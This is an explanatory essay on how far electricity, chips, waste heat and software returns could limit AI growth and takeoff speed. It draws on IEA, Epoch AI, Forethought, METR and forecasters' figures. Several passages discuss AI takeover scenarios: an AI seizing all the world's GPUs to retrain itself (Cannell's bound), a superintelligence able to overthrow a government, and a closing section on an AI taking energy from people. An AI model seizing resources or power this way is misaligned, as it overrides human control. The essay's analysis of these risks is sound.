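Annual doubling of AI's electricity use would become hard to sustain well before AI used a large share of the world's electricity. The first doubling would add 250 TWh, the second 500 TWh and the third, around 2029, 1,000 TWh. World electricity consumption for all purposes, including AI, now grows by roughly 1,000 TWh a year, so the third doubling alone would require about that much new electricity. For the doubling to continue, the world would have to build power stations much faster or other users would have to give up electricity.

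### Why new power takes years

Companies can finish a data centre in two or three years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, but much of the equipment and paperwork it needs takes longer. The waits for equipment are from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's 2026 report, and the figure for grid connection is from Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

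| Item | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| High-end memory for AI chips | 1–2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Connecting a new American power plant to the grid | 4.6 years (under 1.7 in 2005) |
| Gas turbines | 5 years |

Before a grid operator connects a large plant or data centre, its engineers simulate how the addition would change power flows at peak demand. If any line or transformer would overload, the utility must upgrade it first, and the developer of the new project usually pays. American operators mostly process requests in the order they arrive and charge little for them. Developers therefore file speculative requests or request several locations for the same project. They have withdrawn 72 percent of all requests since 2000. Each withdrawal can force engineers to repeat the studies of projects later in the queue, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build.

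In October 2025, requests to connect data centres in Texas totalled 143.5 GW, while the record peak demand on the state's main grid is 85.9 GW. Most of those data centres will never be built, but the projects that are real have to wait in the same queue.

#### Gas turbines on site

Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own power. When xAI's first Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. xAI completed a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days, which Ostrovsky cites as evidence that a determined company can find power quickly.

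Powering data centres with on-site gas turbines is hard to do at scale. A site with no grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden changes in load, so the IEA estimates that it must install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers are reluctant to build many new factories for a boom that may not last. American developers have proposed 47 GW of on-site gas power for data centres, but only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW to be running worldwide by 2030.

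#### Flexible demand and solar power

Grid operators build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that data centres could free 76 GW on the American grid by partly shutting down at those peaks, which would cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent. That is more than twice the power needed to run all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

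A quarter of one percent of a year is 22 hours. The cost of batteries to keep a 1-GW site running through these peak hours depends heavily on how they cluster. If they came in a single stretch, the site would need 22 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which would cost 2.2 billion dollars at 100 dollars per kilowatt-hour. That is about a quarter of the 8.5 billion dollars that such a site costs each year. If the peaks lasted an hour each, the batteries would cost 100 million dollars, or about 1 percent of the site's annual cost.

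Solar panels with batteries can power a data centre without a grid connection. In Texas, panels produce about 20 percent of their rated power averaged over day and night. Supplying 1 kilowatt continuously therefore takes about 5 kilowatts of panels, plus about 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries for the hours without sun. At 10 cents a watt for panels and 100 dollars per kilowatt-hour for batteries, this equipment costs 2,300 dollars, compared with perhaps 20,000 dollars for the AI chip it powers. Installation, land and American import duties would raise the price considerably, and 18 hours of storage does not cover a cloudy week, but even at several times the price, the equipment would cost less than the chip. A 1-GW site would need about 25 square kilometres of panels, not counting the space between them.

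### Are chips or power the tighter limit?

Many people in the industry think power is the main limit on AI computing. Works in Progress quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, predicting that every future data centre will be power-limited, and Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the main constraint on American computing. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reaches the same view because the IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 GW, and grids are barely keeping up. Gartner expects this to happen later, warning that access to power rather than chips may set the limit by 2030 (Amir 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*).

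The operator of the main Texas grid forecasts an electricity shortfall in the summer of 2028. In 2025, PJM, which operates the largest grid in the United States, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand.

Epoch AI's researchers have argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, mainly because AI companies can afford to pay a lot for it. Paying twice the usual price for electricity would raise the total cost of running a data centre by only about 7 percent. But companies can't buy more chips than manufacturers have made, however much they pay. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs, to last at least until the end of 2027.

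Power does not seem to have been the tighter limit in 2025. If it had been, many chips should have sat unplugged. But if capacity doubled from 15 to 30 GW over the year, it averaged about 22 GW, and AI data centres used an average of 18 GW, about 80 percent as much. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover slightly different sets of machines, but it leaves little room for a large stock of idle chips.

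Power could well become a tighter constraint than chips by the end of the decade. Chip buyers can wait out a two-year memory shortage, but a gas turbine ordered in late 2026 arrives in about 2031, after the third doubling. Companies may also struggle to get enough power in one place. Ostrovsky notes that the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW, while a single training run could need 10 GW by 2030. Developers would then have to spread the run across several sites linked by optical fibre, and Epoch AI has outlined how this could work with a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

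### Five more orders of magnitude on Earth

None of these delays is a physical limit. Forethought, in the same rough research note that estimated the limits of chip efficiency, asked how much energy AI could use if human constraints did not matter:

1. When the note appeared in early 2025, AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. That share could grow about 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 percent.
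2. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy capture about 3,000-fold.
3. Multiplying these gives a factor of 300,000, or a little over 5 OOM.

AI already uses 0.8 percent of world electricity, so its share can grow only 13- to 40-fold before reaching 10 to 30 percent.

The second factor is more doubtful. World electricity output averages about 3.8 terawatts (TW), so 3,000 times as much would be about 11,000 TW. The Earth's land receives about 27,000 TW of sunlight on average, so solar panels that convert a quarter of it could deliver about 6,800 TW if they covered all the land. If we start from all primary energy instead, about 20 TW, a 3,000-fold increase would be 60,000 TW, about two thirds of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's entire surface.

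A large but less extreme programme might cover a tenth of the land, an area nearly the size of Russia. It would yield about 680 TW, or 180 times present electricity output. If AI got 10 to 30 percent of that, it would have 2,400 to 7,200 times the power it uses in 2026. That is an increase of 3.4 to 3.9 OOM, one or two OOM short of Forethought's estimate.

### The industrial explosion

People who expect growth on this scale usually assume that AI will do the building. They call the process an industrial explosion. AI and robots would expand the physical economy, which would then produce more robots, power and chips to expand it further. This would start later than an explosion in AI research and run more slowly, because companies can copy software instantly but must manufacture every robot. Proponents divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

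In the first, AI directs human workers. Sensors and headsets could let it coach each worker in real time and coordinate whole factories. The proponents guess that this would make the average worker about twice as productive and the average firm about three times as productive. They also guess that office workers who lose their jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold within a few years.

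Robots replace the human workers in the second stage and build further robots and factories without help. Two rough calculations suggest how fast they could double:

- American manufacturers produced 2.6 trillion dollars of value in 2022 with 5.4 trillion dollars of buildings and machines, so the sector could in principle reproduce its own equipment in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
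- A humanoid robot costs perhaps 100,000 dollars. If it works around the clock and is twice as productive as an average worker who earns 40,000 dollars, it produces 240,000 dollars of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and free AI management shortens it again to about one.

By comparison, the last doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years.

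The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Proponents think these machines might eventually double their numbers in days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks.

#### What those doubling times imply

Growth by Forethought's factor of 300,000 takes about 18 doublings, or 18 years at one doubling a year. But costs tend to fall as production grows, and proponents expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If it doubles after every three, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and all 18 take about six years, with the last taking 11 days. If the growth rate doubles after every five, the total is about nine years.

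So even in this optimistic account, the first few doublings take most of the time, when robots and factories still resemble today's. The speed of nanotechnology hardly affects the total. The total depends mainly on whether an economy run by AI can double its equipment in a year to begin with, and several obstacles make that difficult.

**Materials and energy.** A silicon solar panel takes very roughly a year to generate the energy that went into making it. If panels supply all the power and factories put all of it into making more panels, the supply takes at least about a year to double. Faster growth requires panels with much less material in them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could build and found that it could double in a matter of weeks. The design exists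 only on paper, but it is more direct evidence of how fast the electricity supply could grow than fruit flies are.

Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but doubling the robot population in five months would require finishing them in weeks. Building faster costs more, and nobody knows how much more a 50-fold speed-up would cost.

Permission and land could limit how fast the electricity supply grows. The wait to connect an American power plant to the grid has nearly tripled since 2005, mainly because of how grid operators run the queue. Robots would not shorten that wait, though AI might speed up the engineering studies. A government could waive the rules if it feared losing a race or had lost control of the process. Covering a tenth of the land with solar panels would displace farms and homes, and their owners would resist.

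Epoch AI's main complaint is that futurists have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to invent. Some populations of organisms double in days, so growth that fast is possible, but we can't infer from this how long even a billion expert AIs would need to design a machine that does the same.

### The waste-heat ceiling

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and the planet can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. Zhu and Zhu therefore warn that the Earth's capacity to absorb heat could limit AI.

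The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre of its surface, or 1.2 × 10^17 watts in total, and radiates the same amount away. Seen from space, it radiates like a body at 255 kelvin. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a small fractional increase in heat requires a quarter of that fractional increase in temperature. If people release extra heat equal to 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight, then

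$$\Delta T \approx \frac{255\ \text{K}}{4} \times 0.01 \approx 0.6\ \text{K}$$

This doesn't include feedbacks, such as a warmer atmosphere holding more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposing darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4 watts per square metre and causes about 3 kelvin of warming. By analogy, the 2.4 watts per square metre here would eventually warm the planet by nearly 2 kelvin.

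One percent of absorbed sunlight is 1,200 TW, about 60 times humanity's present use of primary energy, so waste heat is irrelevant to AI's growth this decade. AI would need more than 15 doublings from 28 GW to release that much heat by itself. If thermal power stations supplied the electricity, it would take about one doubling fewer, because they release more energy as waste heat than they deliver as electricity.

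The ceiling applies to nuclear fission, fusion, fossil fuels and power beamed down from space, all of which add heat that the surface would not otherwise receive. Solar power on the ground mostly reuses heat that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but dark panels also absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. Desert sand might reflect 35 percent of sunlight and a panel 10 percent, so the panel absorbs an extra 25 percent of the light, about as much as it turns into electricity. Solar power on bright desert can therefore heat the planet about as much as a fusion plant's electrical output would, while over dark forest or sea it adds very little heat. The programme that covers a tenth of the land would add heat equal to between almost nothing and about 0.6 percent of absorbed sunlight, depending on where the panels went.

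### Data centres in orbit

Computers in space would avoid the waste-heat ceiling, the need for land and the wait for a grid connection. A solar panel in a suitable orbit is in nearly constant sunlight and collects about seven times as much energy in a year as the same panel in Texas.

In November 2025 Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites for orbital data centres by early 2027, and the start-up Starcloud put a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 into orbit the same month. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. These are still tests and requests for permission, and a single H100 draws less than a millionth of the power of the New Carlisle site.

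The main engineering limit is cooling. On Earth, air or water carries heat away from the chips, but in a vacuum a computer can lose heat only by radiation. A surface at absolute temperature *T* radiates

$$P = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

per square metre, where *σ* is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power and *ε*, the emissivity, is about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 300 kelvin, or 27 degrees Celsius, this comes to 413 watts. A flat panel that radiates from both sides loses 827 watts per square metre, if sunlight and warmth from the Earth do not fall on it. A 1-GW data centre therefore needs 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. If each square metre weighed 5 kilograms, including the pipes that carry the coolant, the radiator alone would weigh 6,000 tonnes.

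At 350 kelvin, the same surface radiates 1.9 times as much heat, so the radiator's area falls to about 0.65 square kilometres, but chips leak more current and become less reliable at high temperatures. Both radiators are smaller than the solar array, which would cover about 3 square kilometres at 25 percent efficiency. So physics does not rule out large data centres in orbit, but engineers would have to launch, unfold and maintain structures far larger than any now in space, and keep coolant flowing through them for years.

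Running data centres on free solar power in orbit would save little money, because electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. Launch and repair costs could easily cancel the saving. Putting data centres in orbit makes more sense if delays on the ground become so long that companies will pay a large premium to avoid them, or if AI eventually needs more power than the Earth's surface can supply.

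Forethought's largest estimate comes from the second possibility. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, and Forethought estimates that collectors around the sun could capture a billion times (9 OOM) more energy than solar power on Earth allows. A complete shell of collectors at the Earth's distance from the sun would have 85 percent of the mass of Mercury, even at just 1 kilogram per square metre. A billionfold increase requires about 30 doublings, which would take 30 years at the rate of one doubling a year proposed for the first robot factories, or two and a half years if machines in space could double every month.

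## What the headroom implies for takeoff speed

A distant limit on energy efficiency leaves AI room to improve, but the speed of improvement depends on how much progress extra research brings and how long it takes to put each discovery to use. The fastest way to improve AI also doesn't require better energy efficiency, because better software gets more out of every FLOP on existing chips.

### Returns matter more than room

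Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but further discoveries become harder to make. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

To double efficiency again, the researchers must multiply that total by 2^(1/*r*), and they now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes the following multiple of the time the previous one took:

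$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and that discoveries take effect immediately.

| Returns (*r*) | Each doubling takes | Time for 3 OOM | Time for 12 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 4.5 years | 35,000 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 10 months | 3.3 years |
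| 1.2 | 11% less time than the last | 6 months | 9 months |
| 3.6 | 39% less time than the last | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |

At returns of 0.7, a limit 12 OOM away has no practical effect, because progress nearly stops long before reaching it. At returns of 1.2, 12 OOM of room instead of 3 makes the explosion last only three months longer, though the AI at the end is a billion times more efficient. The distance to the limit mainly affects how capable AI eventually becomes.

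Delays can matter as much as returns. If every tenfold gain requires a new three-month training run, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude takes at least three years, however high the returns are.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, divides AI-driven progress into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine their raw materials.

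| Loop | Main delay | Odds that it accelerates by itself | Room | Cumulative room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 OOM | 12 OOM |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 6 OOM | 18 OOM |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 5 OOM | 23 OOM |

The headroom is measured in effective compute, which counts a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as equal to a doubling of hardware. The total on Earth is 23 orders of magnitude (OOM), and capturing all the sun's energy would raise it to 32. The chip and energy figures behind these totals are probably too high. Without reversible logic or switches that work near the Landauer limit, chips have about 3 OOM of headroom, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land with solar panels would give AI 3.4 to 3.9 OOM more power. With these lower figures, the total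 on Earth falls to about 19 OOM, nearly two thirds of it from software.

The odds come from past returns to research. For software, Epoch AI estimates 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, depending on the area of AI. Davidson and Houlden settled on 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, each doubling of research has historically produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Because AI would supply only the thinking and chips are nearer their limits, Forethought expects fewer doublings in future, but still more than one. Production has the best odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design raises the returns above 1.

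The loops reinforce each other, so the odds rise to 75 percent for software and chip technology together and 90 percent for all three. These odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

AI will probably automate software research first. AI companies can observe their own staff's work and generate the training data themselves, whereas much knowledge of chipmaking passes between specialists at other companies, and testing that knowledge takes physical experiments. The software loop could therefore start soonest and run fastest, but Forethought thinks it has only about an even chance of accelerating. The loops that accelerate most reliably depend on chipmaking, so they are the slowest and the last to start.

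### Where the 12 orders of magnitude in software come from

The software loop is the main way around the energy argument, and Forethought estimates its room as follows:

1. A person's learning up to adulthood takes about 10^24 FLOP.
2. GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, would take about 10^29 FLOP to train, if training grew as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4.
3. If each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, training would be 10^5 times less efficient than human learning. Matching the brain would therefore bring 5 OOM.
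4. Better data and algorithms could surpass the brain by another 4 to 10 OOM.
5. The total is 9 to 15 OOM, with a midpoint of 12.

Step 1 matches Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s multiplied by the billion seconds in about 30 years. His full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put human learning between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, which moves the answer by up to 2 orders of magnitude in either direction.

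The estimate in step 2 now looks too high for the first human-level AI, if that AI arrives soon. Grok 4's training used 246 million H100-hours. At 20 to 70 percent of peak speed, that is 2 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably around 10^27. An AI that matched people after a 10^27 FLOP run would be 3 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, rather than 5.

Step 3 assumes that an operation in a chip is as useful as an operation in a brain, and nobody has a way to measure that.

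Step 4 is the weakest because the reasons behind it, though sensible, don't establish how large the gains beyond the brain would be. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution had to build brains from cells that fit inside a skull. Some people also learn far better than others with similar brains, so the typical brain is not at the limit. In a reply to a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson explained that the estimates came from interviewing people about possible gains, asking them to guess how large those gains would be, and having others review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the uncertainty should be wider.

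Combining the lowest figures (human learning at 10^26 FLOP, AI training at 10^27 FLOP and 4 OOM beyond the brain) gives 5 OOM of headroom, and combining the highest gives 17. Forethought equates 3 OOM of effective compute with a capability jump as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so this range is about two to six such jumps.

### Cannell's bound on retraining

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argued that an AI can't rewrite itself into something far more intelligent within hours, because it would have to train each new version. He calculated how long that would take if the AI seized every suitable GPU in the world:

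$$10^6 \text{ GPUs} \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 86{,}400 \text{ s} \approx 10^{26} \text{ FLOP per day}$$

He estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP and that each further level of capability would take ten times as much. At the high end, even the first step beyond human level would need 10^27 FLOP, which would take all the world's GPUs ten days. At the low end, the AI might climb three levels in a week.

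Cannell thought an AI was unlikely to get so many chips. He guessed that only a tenth of them were available to rent, and estimated that renting them all would cost more than $20 million a day. The chips were also scattered around the world. If training across many sites worked badly, the usable computing power would fall 10- to 100-fold, and each cycle would take 10 to 100 times longer.

The world now has far more chips. Epoch AI put AI capacity at 30 GW at the end of 2025, which would make it about 60 GW at the end of 2026 if it doubled again. Dividing by 2.5 to exclude cooling and other equipment leaves 24 GW for the chips themselves. If their average efficiency is between an H100's and a B200's, they can perform about 4 × 10^27 16-bit FLOP a day, 40 times Cannell's figure. The table compares this with training runs from each period, assuming that all chips run at peak speed.

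| | World, 2023 (Cannell) | World, late 2026 | New Carlisle site, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per day | 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 | 10^26 |
| Large training run | 10^25 (GPT-4) | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Time to repeat that run | 2.4 hours | 6 hours | 10 days |
| Time for a run ten times larger | 1 day | 2.5 days | 3 months |

Anthropic's site at New Carlisle can now do about as much computation as Cannell thought the whole world could in 2023. But training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips, so a cycle takes longer than it did. Real runs use only part of the chips' peak speed, which makes every time in the table 1.4 to 5 times longer. An AI using one company's largest site would therefore need many months to train a successor with ten times the compute.

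Cannell's calculation is sound, but it considers hardware "without software improvement". If an AI finds an algorithm that learns ten times as efficiently, its successor can be trained with no more computation than the last run, or can reach the old level in a tenth of the time. Some improvements don't require full retraining. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected techniques applied after the main training run improve performance as much as 5 to 30 times more compute would, and thinks developers could test some of them within a day.

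So the bound makes a takeoff within hours or days very unlikely. It does not exclude one that lasts several months.

### Are large software gains likely?

Cannell doubts that software can improve much, because evolution and human engineers converged on similar neural networks. Evolution did so repeatedly, in distant lineages, over half a billion years. He concludes that a radically better design is unlikely to be easy to find, and that "giant inscrutable matrices" are probably close to the best possible.

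He compared AI software to video games. Each new generation of consoles allowed new kinds of game, and programmers needed only a few years to use the hardware fully. No programmer today, however clever, could run a modern game engine on an Atari from the 1970s. If AI software follows hardware in the same way, an AI programmer will find few improvements that people have missed.

Measured progress is faster than this comparison suggests. Effective training compute has grown about tenfold a year. The raw FLOP used in training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for software. Other estimates of the software gain are threefold to fourfold a year. At threefold a year, algorithms have become nearly 50 times as efficient since Cannell wrote in 2023, through refinements to the design he thought was near its best.

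His own figures also suggest that training could become more efficient. If a human brain learns with the equivalent of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and a 10^27 FLOP training run has not produced an AI that can do everything a person can, then current training is at least 10 to 1,000 times less efficient than human learning.

On the other hand, these gains came steadily, as Cannell expected. He was arguing against a sudden leap of many OOM. At threefold a year, 12 OOM would take 25 years. A software explosion requires AI to increase that rate many times over while the number of chips stays nearly the same.

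### Does research need more computing power?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so even a million tireless AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

The number of ideas a site can test depends on how large each test has to be. At peak speed, New Carlisle could complete about 36 runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year, or 3,600 runs of 10^25 FLOP. The site can support a large research programme if small runs reliably predict which ideas work at full scale, but it can test only about three ideas a month if each one needs a full-size run.

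Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a study in which researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab surveyed past algorithmic advances and ran some small experiments. They found that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances, and could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. The human researchers behind those advances had more compute every year and little reason to economise, so AI researchers might manage with less.

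#### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists model the problem with a formula that combines compute *K* and labour *L*, both set to 1 at today's level:

$$\text{pace of progress} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter *ρ* describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When it is negative, a fixed supply of either one limits how fast progress can go. With *ρ* = −0.2 and compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it 10 times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it 32 times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts this limit at about 30.

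A ceiling of 30 would still fit a decade of research into four months. But the formula is very sensitive to *ρ*. The ceiling is only 2 at *ρ* = −1, and over 1,000 at −0.1. Once research effort reaches any ceiling, it can't grow to keep up with the rising difficulty of new discoveries, so progress slows again.

Critics object that the ceiling depends on an arbitrary starting point. If the formula were calibrated to a company with today's chips and a single, very slow researcher, it would predict that no amount of extra talent could make progress more than 30 times as fast. Real AI companies have surely exceeded that limit. The formula may describe small changes around the present balance of chips and staff, but nobody has tested it on a thousandfold increase.

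#### Returns when compute is fixed

A milder model, which has no ceiling, makes progress proportional to labour and compute, each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* sets compute's power at about two thirds. If compute stays fixed, only about a third of the returns remain, so returns of 1.2 to both inputs together would fall to 0.4, too low for progress to accelerate. On this model, an explosion needs combined returns above 3.

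Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 is not directly comparable, because they had already tried to isolate the returns to thinking alone. The dispute is partly over how large that adjustment should be. This is hard to settle from past data because labour and compute grew together, so the post proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson are more optimistic. They accept that fixed compute and months of retraining would slow an explosion, but think there are plausible workarounds. One would be to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, which also frees chips for experiments.

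If the pessimists are right, energy becomes important again, because faster research would need more chips, more efficient chips or more power, all of which have long delays. Forethought calls one version of this the bumpy scenario, in which a rapid software explosion stalls after about 3 OOM and progress then waits for hardware. In its gradual scenario, software and chip design together are too weak to drive acceleration, and growth has to wait for robots and factories. Its rapid scenario is the only one in which software gains 6 OOM or more within months, and those gains help AI shorten the later delays.

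### What is left when human-level AI arrives

Cannell originally inferred that if the brain is near the physical limit, AI will have used up most of its hardware headroom by the time it matches the brain's intelligence. This is true only if AI has to match the brain's energy efficiency first.

It doesn't have to, because electricity is cheap enough for a human-level AI to use 1 kilowatt or even 20. The headroom left when such an AI arrives is

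$$\frac{\text{limit for chips}}{\text{efficiency of chips when human-level AI arrives}}$$

The remaining headroom depends on how efficient chips are when human-level AI arrives, not on how efficient the brain is. If human-level AI arrives on chips like Nvidia's Rubin, efficiency can still improve about 150-fold before reaching the CMOS limit for 8-bit arithmetic. If it arrives only when chips reach 10^14 operations per joule, the highest of the common estimates for the brain, efficiency can improve 12-fold.

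One percent of the world's electricity could run 36 million AI systems at 1 kilowatt each. If chips became 150 times more efficient and reached the limit, the same power could run more than 5 billion. Even if the brain is efficient, that does not imply that AI will stall soon after matching people.

But as Byrnes argued, better chips would arrive too late to contribute much to a takeoff that lasts months. The remaining headroom affects what happens in the years after human-level AI, especially if software progress stalls.

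Cannell also inferred that human-level AI would arrive late, near the end of Moore's law. In 2023 he expected smooth progress towards a singularity in about 2048. Many forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner.

### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

The most direct evidence on the software loop comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

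The team estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

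The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the messier parts of research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the central judgement.

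Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

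It is disputed how much of the acceleration was caused by AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. This research compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as the explanation. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise it only 1.46-fold. Accounting for the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

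If AI's labour caused most of the speed-up, the software loop may continue on existing chips. If the speed-up required a matching increase in chips, it depended on a supply that nobody can expand in weeks.

### Current forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7-fold. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had given such a speed-up by November 2026 less than a 4 percent chance, even under their most aggressive assumptions. The speed-up implies an even larger gain in labour, because in Tadepalli's model, raising overall progress 1.7-fold through labour alone takes 2.6 times as much labour.

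Using several methods, they now expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July to September 2027 |
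| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI adds to their work | mid-2028 |
| Their full model, fitted to the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Only the full model allows for automation speeding up further automation. The methods draw heavily on METR's assessment and data from Anthropic, so an error in that evidence would shift several of them together. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

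Their forecasts have moved repeatedly. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that move by more than a year in a few months are not precise, though the recent changes have all been towards earlier dates.

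Paul Christiano, whom Carlsmith consulted about the brain, gives a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Like Lifland and colleagues, he assumes nobody slows down.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the CMOS model and is now at Google DeepMind, expects a slower takeoff. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he put the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. On present evidence, Erdil doubts that a fixed pool of chips and real-world data can sustain many orders of magnitude of improvement. His median date for full automation is 2040.

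The hardware headroom left at human-level AI depends on when it arrives. If AI automates its own research in 2027, nearly all of the CMOS headroom will remain, but the software feedback loop will run too fast for hardware gains to contribute much at first. If full automation arrives in 2040 and chips keep improving at 29 to 40 percent a year, the CMOS limit will be only about one to four times the efficiency that Rubin's successors have reached by then. Cannell would then be roughly right to expect a late arrival with little hardware headroom, but the cause would be the additional years of chip improvement rather than the brain's efficiency.

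## Why an AI might seek more energy

An AI that wants more computation can improve its chips, get more electricity, or both. Physical limits affect how it would divide its effort between them. Whether it wants more computation at all depends on its goals. Its choice between buying energy and taking it from people would depend on its opportunities as well as its goals.

### The argument that most goals need resources

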